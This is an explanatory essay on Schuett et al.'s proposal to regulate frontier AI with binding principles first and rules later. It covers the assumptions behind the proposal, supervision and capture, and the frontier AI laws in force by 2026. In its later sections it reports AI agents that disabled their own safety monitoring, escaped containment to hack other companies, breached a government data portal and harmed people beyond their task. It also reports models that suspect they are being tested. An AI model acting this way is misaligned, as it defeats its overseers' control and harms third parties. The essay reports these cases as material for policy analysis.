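# "From Principles to Rules" (Schuett et al., 2024): A Proposal for Regulating Frontier AI

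## How does the paper decide what should be a principle and what a rule?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) asks how specific the law should be when it regulates the developers of the most capable AI systems. Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier, Leonie Koessler and Ben Garfinkel wrote the paper as a chapter for an Oxford University Press handbook. They recommend that lawmakers start with binding but general principles, under close oversight, and probably move to more specific rules later.

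The paper places each requirement separately on a spectrum of specificity. A principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is at the general end, and developers have to work out what it requires of them. Frontier AI here means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A rule at the specific end prescribes the behaviour itself, for example that developers must fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. One statute can contain both principles and rules, so Schuett et al. think it is an oversimplification to describe a whole regime as general or specific.

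A duty to test models, for example, could be written as a principle, a rule, or something in between. The loosest version would only require companies to use adequate methods for testing their systems. A tighter version would name model evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), list the kinds of capability to look for, and require companies to involve independent testers and consider the results when deciding whether to release a model. The tightest version would prescribe a detailed testing regime.

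### Three levels of rule-making

Specificity also depends on who writes the requirement. The authors distinguish three levels. Legislation means laws that a legislature passes, such as an Act of Congress or the EU's AI Act (which counts as legislation here, although EU lawyers call it a "Regulation"). Regulation means rules that an agency or another part of the executive issues. Voluntary standards are technical specifications from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some of these standards still carry legal weight. In the EU, authorities presume that a company that meets a standard from an officially appointed body has also complied with the law that the standard supports.

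In the paper's scheme, each level adds detail to the one above, so agency rules are always more specific than the statute they build on, and standards more specific than the agency rules. Under a rule-based approach, the statute is still somewhat abstract, but the agency rules and standards are fairly specific. Under a principle-based approach, the agency rules stay abstract too, and even the standards may add only a little detail. Someone who read only the statutes could therefore have trouble telling the two approaches apart.

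"From Principles to Rules" acknowledges that the scheme is a simplification. It omits constitutional law and some instruments specific to the EU, such as guidelines from national authorities. It also doesn't cover how binding a requirement is or how a regulator would enforce it.

### The eight questions

"From Principles to Rules" uses eight questions to decide whether a requirement should be a principle or a rule. Four determine how specific the requirement can be before it becomes needlessly burdensome or misses its aim. The other four determine whether the legislature, the agency or a standards body should write the detail. Most of the questions come from older work on regulation. In *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a 2018 study for the British business department, Decker listed eleven contextual factors that largely overlap with these questions, but warned that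 little empirical work had systematically compared the two approaches.

How specific a requirement can be depends above all on how well people understand the risks and whether they know what behaviour would reduce them. To judge how well the risks are understood, Schuett and colleagues ask whether experts agree, how quickly the risks are changing, and whether there is a "risk model", an account of the chain of events that leads to harm. A rule can sensibly prescribe behaviour only if people know what works, and that is harder to establish when the behaviour is complex or the right choice varies between companies and contexts. If either kind of knowledge is missing, the requirement stays general.

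By contrast, the more legal certainty matters, the more specific a requirement should be, so that companies can tell in advance whether their conduct is lawful. Policymakers have to weigh this against the aim of reducing risk. The last ceiling question is whether companies' incentives match the regulator's objective. A company with a large appetite for risk will interpret a vague principle poorly, but it will also look for loopholes in a precise rule. The authors consider it unclear which of these concerns should take priority.

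The eight questions do not cover how bad the harm could be. This gap is surprising because Decker found that some regulators relied mainly on rules where hazards were evident or risks were high, and reported the view that rules will always be a necessary backstop where conduct could cause widespread and catastrophic harm. When a risk is both enormous and poorly understood, the framework gives weight only to the poor understanding, on the ground that a precise rule may well fail to reduce a risk nobody understands.

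Once the ceiling on detail is set, "From Principles to Rules" would assign the writing of any detail it allows to the body with the best expertise and information, considering both what each candidate has now and what it could acquire. Theaper also considers how often the requirement will need updating. Legislatures are usually the slowest to revise requirements, but delegating the work does not guarantee speed, since standards bodies can be slow too, especially when many parties have to reach consensus.

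The choice also depends on the incentives of whoever writes the requirements. An agency that cares only about avoiding accidents may ignore the harm to innovation, which is a reason to leave more to a standards body. But a standards body controlled by industry may neglect the harm to everyone else, which is a reason to leave more to the agency. The last consideration is whether those higher up can oversee those below. An agency should hesitate to delegate if the standards process is opaque or the delegation is irreversible. It can protect itself by keeping the power to decide whether meeting a standard counts as meeting the law.

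"From Principles to Rules" doesn't weight the eight answers or explain how to add them up, and it calls the framework "a rather coarse tool".

### One requirement, worked through

One example is how specific a law should be if it requires a responsible capability scaling policy, a developer's internal policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safety measures. Such a policy typically names the capabilities that would call for extra protection and commits the company to test for them. It also sets out the measures the company will take if it finds them, and commits it to pause development and deployment if it cannot put those measures in place. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. These policies are now usually called "frontier safety policies", and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, written when Anthropic's policy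 had reached version 2.2, counts twelve developers that have published one.

Schuett and colleagues answer that experts understand many of the risks poorly and that the risks are changing fast. They also find the right behaviour unclear, because attempts to set capability thresholds have barely begun, no best practices exist for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and experts disagree widely about which safety measures suit which capabilities. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the list from which they took this practice, supports them. Its drafters wanted thresholds testable enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one, but conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to detect every identified risk reliably.

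Those two answers already limit how specific the wording should be. "From Principles to Rules" does not discuss legal certainty or company incentives in its passage on scaling policies, but it covers both elsewhere in the chapter. It describes frontier developers as rich enough to live with legal uncertainty, so certainty adds little reason for more specific wording. It also predicts that market incentives will lead developers to underinvest in safety, which is a reason for close oversight but does not settle how specific the wording should be.

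"From Principles to Rules" concludes that none of the legislatures, agencies or standards bodies is well placed to specify the details of the requirement. Companies have most of the expertise, as well as proprietary information about what their models can do and how well their safety measures work. The requirement may also need revising faster than these bodies usually manage. The paper therefore recommends that companies write their own policies and that regulators concentrate on overseeing them.

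This conclusion stretches the framework, whose questions about incentives and oversight were meant for agencies and standards bodies. The authors do not answer those questions for this requirement, even though it leaves the details to the developer, the one party whose incentives they distrust. Much of the case for a general requirement therefore depends on whether an agency can supervise the developer, rather than a standards body.

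The resulting law would require developers to adopt and maintain a scaling policy, and would describe the policy's purpose and main components in broad terms. It would not set the thresholds or specify which evaluations to run or when. The authors suggest that legislation could be at least as specific as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

For model reporting, by contrast, "From Principles to Rules" argues that lawmakers can already specify the categories of information developers should report. Formats exist for much of this information, such as model cards and system cards (documents in which a developer describes a model, or the whole system around it) and incident databases. A reporting duty can be precise even when nobody knows how to make a model safe, because a developer can state which tests it ran and what the results were whether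 or not experts agree on which results should cause alarm. The lack of knowledge that keeps requirements for scaling policies general is therefore a much weaker reason to keep reporting duties general. Precise reporting duties also give regulators some of the information they lack to judge everything else.

### Verdicts on the nine practices

"From Principles to Rules" applies its framework to all nine practices on the UK government's list. The government published the list shortly before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, as a guide for companies and for readers of their safety policies. It said that the list was not policy "that must be enacted" and that some of the measures might prove infeasible or undesirable. The paper treats the list as law only to try out the framework.

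| Practice | Verdict for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | General | Experts have not settled the risks, the thresholds or the matching safety measures |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | General | The science is young, and the best way to test differs between models |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Can be specific | Lawmakers can already list categories of information to report |
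| Security controls, including securing model weights | Middle | AI-specific attacks remain uncertain, but much existing security knowledge carries over |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for software flaws, looser for AI-specific ones | Established programmes offer norms for software; for flaws in models, fixes and safe disclosure are unclear |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Fairly specific, with reservations | Standards from other fields are adaptable, but current techniques are unreliable |
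| Research on risks posed by AI | General | Experts disagree about priorities and methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | General | The most effective techniques will probably change |
| Data input controls and audits | General | Nobody yet knows the full range of risks that a dataset can pose |

"From Principles to Rules" recommends that even standards bodies be cautious about specifying evaluations in detail. Evaluations depend on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do by giving it tools, better prompts or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The best approach can differ considerably from one model to the next, and a developer's own staff know their model best, so a detailed official protocol could go out of date quickly or suit some models badly.

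Security requirements can be closer to rules because people outside AI companies know more about security. National security agencies have long experience of sophisticated attackers, including hostile states, and some of their knowledge is classified. Schuett and colleagues therefore expect that regulators and standards bodies can, if they draw on those agencies, write effective requirements for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could use to run it).

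For several practices, the answer differs from one part to another. Programmes that reward outsiders for finding software flaws have settled customs. They protect the person who reports a flaw, state what the company will pay for, and allow publication after a set number of days to encourage a quick fix. Those customs suit a bug that shows one user another user's chat history, but they work less well when a model leaks sensitive training data, because it may be unclear how to fix the fault, and publishing it could help attackers. For research, the authors would likewise keep a duty to study AI risks general, but think that a duty to give outside researchers access to models could be more specific.

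Schuett et al.'s position on content identifiers, such as watermarks in AI-generated images, is the hardest to determine. They first say that requirements should plausibly be rather specific, since standards for tracing where content came from already exist. They then say that new problems, such as labelling what AI agents produce, need new standards, which should be somewhat abstract because best practices are missing. They end by favouring a principle-based approach with more oversight, to make use of the companies' expertise. These statements are consistent if "specific" applies to familiar provenance problems and "abstract" to the new ones, but Schuett et al. do not make that distinction, and the practice could equally be placed in the middle of the table.

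Schuett et al. do not want standards bodies to dictate techniques for preventing misuse, since the better ones keep changing. Standards bodies could instead set objectives, such as a certain level of robustness to jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards). Such a target could be numerically exact and still leave the method entirely to the developer, so it has no obvious place on a single scale from general to specific.

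Schuett and colleagues are substantially uncertain about exactly where many of the practices belong between principle and rule. They also note that the British list they started from is fairly specific, which favours rules, so they described each practice as abstractly as they could. Even then, working from a list excludes the purest kind of principle-based law, which would not mention separate areas of safety practice at all.

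### The recommended sequence

Most of the nine verdicts are closer to principles than to rules, so "From Principles to Rules" recommends that lawmakers begin by making high-level principles binding, for example that developers must reduce the risks from frontier AI systems to an acceptable level. A developer could comply by adopting a high-quality scaling policy. Lawmakers should also add specific rules wherever these are already possible, and the paper gives reporting as an example. It also warns legislatures, agencies and standards bodies alike against overspecification, which means writing in more detail than current knowledge supports.

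A principle this broad does little unless someone checks how companies apply it, so "From Principles to Rules" pairs it with close oversight. Regulators would need information, which probably means both reporting duties and powers to investigate. They could require a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough) before each deployment of a new frontier system. Some regulators could also be stationed permanently in the developers' offices. Regulators would also need the discretion to correct practices that violate the principles. Independent third parties would test models for dangerous capabilities and audit the companies' claims, including the claim that they have followed their own safety policies.

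The remaining recommendation is to build up regulatory capacity "urgently". An agency must be able to judge whether a safety case is sound and whether a scaling policy is serious. "From Principles to Rules" proposes that the agency's own staff eventually make these judgements, with help from independent experts until then. It does not delay the binding principles in the meantime, so the regime would start work while its regulators were still learning. This is a real risk, because a regulator who cannot assess a safety case has little choice but to accept it, and the binding principle then comes close to self-regulation.

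All this would apply only to companies that develop frontier systems. "From Principles to Rules" favors a less burdensome approach for the vast majority of AI systems, whose risks are smaller and better understood.

Over time the regime should "likely become more rule-based", as best practices emerge and regulators gain capacity. The eight questions show how that could happen for a given requirement. If evaluators settled on a reliable way to test for a dangerous capability, it would become clear what behaviour the law should prescribe, and the requirement could be more specific. If an agency hired people who understood the tests, it could write the detail that companies now write for themselves. "From Principles to Rules" notes that requirements can also move from specific to general, so it presents the shift towards rules as likely but not certain.

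"From Principles to Rules" gives no date or trigger for moving from principles to rules. It does not say how widely companies must follow a practice before it counts as best practice, or how much expertise an agency needs before it starts writing rules. If companies converge on sound testing methods while the agency remains understaffed, it is unclear whether rules should follow. The paper also does not name a body to review the requirements and decide when to make the change.

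Schuett and colleagues also leave open how requirements should be enforced. They list measures that would apply after a violation, such as liability for damages, fines or the removal of a system from the market, and measures that would apply beforehand, such as licences, safety cases or compulsory insurance. They expect that regulators will need a combination but don't say which. The choice could matter as much to a developer as the wording of the requirement. Two identical principles, at the same point on the spectrum from principles to rules, would work differently if one were backed by a licence that the regulator could refuse before release and the other by fines that the company could contest after release.

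## Does the case for starting with principles hold up?

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on seven assumptions, labelled A to G. They concede that a regime with more rules might be preferable if someone contests any of these assumptions.

| | Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Experts understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change fast | Requirements have to adapt, so regulators need discretion |
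| B | Many safety practices are immature | A prescribed practice may restrict useful AI without making it safe |
| C | Developers are best placed to invent better practices | The law should leave them room, and a reason, to do so |
| D | Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Someone has to watch developers closely |
| E | Regulators have little expertise or information | Developers should carry the burden of working out what is safe |
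| F | Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Oversight is feasible even where rule-writing is not |
| G | Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | The main cost of principles falls on firms that can bear it |

Immature practices and fast-changing risks are reasons to expect detailed rules to work poorly, but they don't explain why a general principle would work. A principle works only if someone can judge whether a company has done enough. Only assumption F, that regulators can make this judgment, addresses that requirement.

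### Is judging easier than writing rules?

Schuett and colleagues say that assessing a safety practice is "significantly easier" than specifying one. They think regulators already have some of the expertise they need, or soon will, and can get the rest from independent specialists. They offer no evidence that assessment is easier, but the claim is plausible in simple cases. For example, a regulator who compares several developers' safety cases can notice that one company never tested whether its model helps with biological weapons, even if the regulator could not have designed that test.

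The comparison is weaker when the evidence itself is flawed. To spot weak elicitation, a reviewer must know roughly what good testers would have found. The reviewer must also decide how much risk is acceptable, and an official who can decide that consistently across companies has already done much of the work of writing a rule.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found such work hard. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It has since resumed most of them. A new regulator should expect worse trouble,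 since AISI is a specialist body with three years of experience. Access to the companies does not solve the problem either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluators' results useful once companies have let them in.

Without this capacity, the regime drifts towards self-regulation. Schuett and colleagues reject self-regulation because of developers' incentives, because the harm to outsiders could exceed what a developer can pay, and because they think democratic governments should have a say in a technology this consequential. The same objections apply to a regulator that approves whatever developers submit.

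If regulators lack the expertise to judge a safety case, detailed rules would not necessarily work better, because the same regulators could not write a good testing protocol either. They could still enforce a crude rule, such as the limit the chapter mentions on the computing power developers may use to train a model. Checking such a limit takes far less expertise than judging a safety case, but the chapter describes computing power as only a proxy for capability, and capability as only a proxy for risk. If Assumption F fails while regulators still lack expertise, no point on the spectrum from principles to rules works well, so this assumption matters more than the others.

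*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats state capacity as less of an obstacle. It argues that so few firms build frontier systems that the law can keep up with their work without a massive near-term increase in that capacity, and it proposes that government license private bodies to oversee the firms. This mostly shifts the shortage of expertise rather than solving it, because officials would still have to know whether a licensed body was doing its job.

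### Distrust of developers supports both approaches

Schuett and colleagues admit that assumption D could favour either side, but they don't settle which. That probably depends on the quality of oversight. If oversight is weak, a reluctant company will at least do what a rule prescribes, whereas under a principle it can do very little and call that adequate. Skilled supervisors change this, because they can reject a bad interpretation of a principle but have limited room to object when a company has met the letter of a rule. Distrust of developers therefore favours principles only if assumption F holds.

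Schuett and colleagues name three conditions under which a rules-heavy approach might be better: adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can turn them into requirements; others, such as academics, can innovate on safety about as well as developers can; and legal certainty is a key policy aim. They judge that these conditions do not currently hold. Requiring all three is stricter than their own method, since they already accept specific reporting duties without asking whether academics could invent better reports. For a single requirement, the first condition seems to matter most.

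### Three earlier regimes

US nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order to the one the chapter recommends. It began with concrete rules, which the regulator's own experts wrote to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. The rules did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and critics also found them too burdensome. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues attribute the different starting point to regulators initially knowing more than industry, because the US military had developed nuclear technology first. They say this is "certainly not the case" with AI.

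That explanation is reasonable, and the history gives some support to the paper's warning about premature detail, since even expert rule-writers missed important risks. But by the time the Commission loosened its rules, engineers could estimate how often a reactor core was likely to be damaged, so inspectors could check whether a general safety goal was being met. Frontier AI has no agreed measure of that kind, as the LessWrong essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out. Its author thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over rules. It may, but it also means that an AI regulator would have to enforce a general goal without the kind of measure that made one workable for reactors.

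British financial regulation before the 2008 crisis is a closer match. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) built its regime around eleven short principles, one of which required firms to maintain adequate financial resources. It also kept a long rulebook, but in the years before the crisis it promoted a shift towards principles. Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing from financial markets. Lending in those markets largely stopped in August 2007, and within weeks depositors were queuing to withdraw their money. The FSA's internal auditors concluded in 2008 that too few staff had supervised the bank, that managers had not checked the quality of their work, and that the supervisors had failed to press the bank about the weakness in its business model.

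A 2009 review by the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, traced this partly to the FSA's belief that a bank's own board was better placed than a regulator to judge the risks of its business. Assumptions C and E are very similar beliefs about AI developers. The belief may well have been true of banks, but it still led the FSA to scrutinize them too little. General wording was only part of the problem. International agreements set banks' capital requirements in numerical detail, and those rules also left many banks with too little capital.

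New Zealand's leaky buildings show what can happen when nobody sees the harm for years. The Building Act of 1991 brought in a code that set performance requirements, such as outside walls that keep moisture out, and let builders choose how to meet them. Many builders used smooth plaster-style cladding with no drainage gap behind it, over timber framing that later standards no longer required them to treat against rot. Water got in, could not drain, and rotted the frames. Local councils and private certifiers had approved the houses, and the builders chose and paid the certifiers. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. Peter May, in a 2003 article that Schuett and colleagues cite, treated the episode as a problem of accountability.

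The certifiers are the most worrying part of this story for AI, because Schuett and colleagues do not say who should choose or pay the independent testers and auditors they recommend.

The best defence of the paper is that it calls for intensive supervision, which neither the FSA nor New Zealand's building authorities practised. A regulator with staff in the developer's offices would be very different from one that leaves a fragile bank to its board. This is a fair defence of the design, but it is less reassuring about whether a regulator would supervise this closely in practice, because the FSA had wide legal powers and lacked mainly the staff and the will to use them. Close supervision can also fail. After 2008, critics of bank supervision argued that examiners who studied each institution in isolation had neglected the dangers that arose between institutions.

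None of these cases settles the matter for AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control and accountability of frontier AI, argues that other industries built their checks for slower risks that stayed within one country and that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. Owners could repair a rotting house, for example. An AI system might also read the inspector's checklist and plan around it, which a reactor or a wall cannot do.

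### When is supervisory discretion justified?

Regulating by principles requires supervisors with real power. Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) argues that a government should grant such power when no other approach to regulation can achieve its objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the objective. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

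Supervision here means broad powers to gather information, combined with discretion about how to act on it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes how this could work. A statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, ask for more information when something worried them, and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might do little more than spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

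This fills in much of what the chapter leaves vague about "close oversight." It does not resolve the doubt about assumption F, though, because Wills's third test depends on the same assumption. Supervision can achieve its objective only if the supervisors understand what they see, and Wills lists sufficient technical expertise among the requirements. His case does add that supervision is a way to acquire expertise, since officials learn from years of reading a company's documents and attending its meetings. That is an advantage over waiting for an expert agency to exist before regulating.

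The obvious danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an earlier report led by Markus Anderljung, who also co-wrote the principles chapter, warned that regulation that draws on industry expertise may be biased towards industry. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* distinguishes material capture from cultural capture. Material capture works through money, most famously when firms hire former regulators at much higher pay. In cultural capture, supervisors take on the outlook of the people they meet daily. Both risks are greater under supervision than under fixed rules, because supervisors choose what to investigate and how hard to press, often confidentially.

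Wills's countermeasures include the following:

- moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years
- a cooling-off period of several years before a company may hire its former supervisor
- examining one issue across several companies at once
- overlapping agencies, so that a company would have to capture more than one
- outside review of supervisors' work, and a designated devil's advocate

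Most of these measures come from banking and nuclear power, and some will be harder to apply to AI. Supervisors who rotate between companies lose some of the detailed knowledge of a single company that makes supervision valuable. A long cooling-off period will deter the specialists an agency most needs, because the few frontier developers are also the main employers in their field. Comparing companies on a single issue looks more promising, because there are so few that an agency could examine them all.

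Officials with discretion can also be too harsh or arbitrary, and Wills acknowledges a tension with the rule of law. For example, the advocacy group ARI says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". When criteria are unspecified, a developer cannot tell what would satisfy the government, and the public cannot tell whether rival developers are treated alike. Published criteria and written reasons would help with both problems, with little loss of flexibility. They would also move the regime slightly towards rules, since companies would treat each published decision as a guide to the next.

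Two further objections have more practical answers. Supervisors who hold sensitive technical information are a target for hackers, so the LessWrong essay proposes that they do their deepest inspections on company premises and take no copy of the model away. Supervisors' responsibilities may also grow to include privacy or discrimination, which would draw their attention away from the most serious risks. The essay proposes making other regulators clearly responsible for those concerns, though its author admits that this would be difficult.

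### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence mostly supports the first assumption, that experts understand the risks poorly and that the risks change fast. AISI, which has studied more than 30 frontier systems, describes an "extraordinary pace of development" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By October 2026, it was warning in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development itself. This favours principles, because a detailed rule from 2024 about tests before release would have missed dangers that arise while a company is still building a model or using it internally. The chapter's suggestion of a safety case before each deployment has the same weakness, unless "deployment" includes internal use.

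The state of evaluation science is harder to judge. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces the institute's May 2026 report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how the auditing and monitoring of AI could degrade. Seven months later, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

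If a model behaves well because it detects signs of a test, evaluators learn little about how it will behave elsewhere. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars, which recognised the official emissions test and ran more cleanly during it, as a case of gaming the rules. Volkswagen's engineers designed that deception, but an AI model could produce a similar result without anyone at the company that built it intending it. This is a strong reason not to fix today's alignment tests in law. But a supervisor who applies a general principle will often rely on the same tests, so the finding also weakens assumption F and favours neither approach.

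Other parts of the science are further along. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, although every system the institute tested remained vulnerable. A regulator can count hours of expert effort, so lawmakers could plausibly set a specific minimum. In July 2026 an international network of government institutes also completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), though its members still had open questions about testing agents. Best practices are starting to exist for some requirements,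 and *From Principles to Rules* says this should lead to more rules.

The jailbreak findings also bear on assumption C, since developers do seem able to improve their own safeguards when they try. That supports leaving them room to innovate. But the same UK government report found that protection still varied across companies, so the better methods had not reached every company. A specific minimum standard would require the weakest developers to improve and need not stop the strongest from going further. This evidence favours using principles to guide developers' methods and a few rules to set the minimum results they must achieve.

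Companies' own safety policies give the clearest evidence on incentives. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or came close to passing, a dangerous capability threshold without adequate protection. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, that this decision was one of the complaints behind the statement. The change strengthens the case for binding law of some kind, but it also exposes a weakness in letting developers write their own policies, because a law that required only a policy with certain broad components might have allowed it. A narrow rule would help, such as one that bars developers from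 weakening a commitment until the regulator has reviewed the change.

OpenAI's incidents favour a specific rule for reporting but a general duty for prevention. The company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). In one of the incidents, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). A fixed reporting deadline would address that delay far better than a duty to be suitably open. Prevention is harder to write specific rules for. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring,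 and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. Lawmakers can hardly specify how to prevent a fault that the developer cannot explain.

Whether the frontier still consists of a handful of rich firms depends on where one draws the line. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts three to six US companies at the level where catastrophic risks arise. Firms of that size can cope with legal uncertainty, and with so few of them the regulator can judge case by case. As the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued, rules are worth the effort of writing mainly when officials apply them often. But in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that the best downloadable model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. A law that covers only the leaders can rely on principles for now. If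 it also has to cover every developer who reaches the same capabilities a few months later, it will apply to more and smaller companies, and the case for clear rules becomes stronger.

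## How was the paper received, and what have lawmakers done since?

*From Principles to Rules* has attracted little sustained discussion. The three works that draw on it most openly each involve at least one of its authors, and none disputes its main argument.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) makes the fullest use of the principles paper. Three of the five authors, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, also co-wrote the earlier paper. Buhl, Sett and colleagues compare two ways to check whether a developer has managed its risks. The regulator can set specific rules, or let the developer choose its methods and then review its safety case. The authors prefer safety cases under conditions that mostly restate the earlier paper's assumptions.

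Buhl and colleagues make two new points. The first is that high risk is a reason to prefer safety cases, because a grave danger justifies a greater burden on the developer. The eight questions in *From Principles to Rules* had left out the size of the harm. The second is that rules take a regulator more work to write, and principles take more work to enforce, so limited capacity does not clearly favour either approach. That weakens assumption F, that judging practices is easier than writing rules. They add that safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator reviewed them properly.

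The other two works concern British law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cites the paper when it recommends a principles-based approach that leaves room for new safety practices. Anderljung and people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the report, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. The report recommends keeping AISI out of regulation and expresses doubt that the UK urgently needs a new regulator for frontier AI. In the meantime, it suggests, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence. The report therefore adopts the flexible wording that Schuett and colleagues recommend but postpones the expert supervisor meant to make that wording work.

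Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, stay closer to the original proposal. They propose three general duties for frontier companies: not to expose society to intolerable risks, to prevent the theft of models, and to give relevant information to regulators and users. An independent regulator with supervisory powers would enforce these duties, and AISI would advise it. They also warn that companies may leave the British market if its requirements go much further than what the companies already do, which is a bigger problem for Britain than for the US or the EU.

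None of this is evidence that the paper influenced any legislature. The law firm ZwillGen, for instance, traces much of California's law to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request.

### How the laws compare with the proposed sequence

Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with general duties, overseeing them closely and urgently building expertise, then probably adding more rules later. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the EU had passed frontier AI laws that include parts of this approach.

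| | General duties | Oversight | Regulatory capacity | Movement towards specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Reports to the state and fines, but no compulsory audits | The emergency services office receives reports; the state is still setting up auditor schemes | Recommendations for standards set by the state |
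| EU, AI Act | Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks | The AI Office can demand information, test models and seek fines | A dedicated office that also promotes AI | A voluntary code with detailed measures and deadlines |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | Incident reports and fines | A new office inside the state's financial regulator | A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents |
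| Illinois, SB 315 | Close to California's | Compulsory independent audits | Relies heavily on a young auditing profession | The audit requirement itself |
| US federal government | No frontier AI statute | Case-by-case restrictions on releases | A federal testing centre without power to block releases | Several proposals for testing before release |
| UK | Promised in 2024, but no bill by July 2025 | Voluntary testing by AISI | Strong technical staff without regulatory powers | No statute to build on |

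### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's legislature, describes the law as focused largely on public reporting.

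The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, when it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), it must also cover reviews before the company uses a model extensively within its own business. The paper's proposal for a safety case before each deployment might not have covered such internal use. The company still chooses its own thresholds and tests, much as Schuett and colleagues recommended for scaling policies.

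SB 53 does not include the broader duty that "From Principles to Rules" recommended, to reduce risk to an acceptable level. A company can comply by publishing a modest safety framework and following it. It can also weaken the framework later as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, a requirement that does little to prevent such changes.

SB 53 also provides little oversight. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits and the ability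 to shut models down.

The first serious test of SB 53's reporting duty went badly. OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. They must report a model's deception of its own developer only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent can break into another company without meeting either condition.

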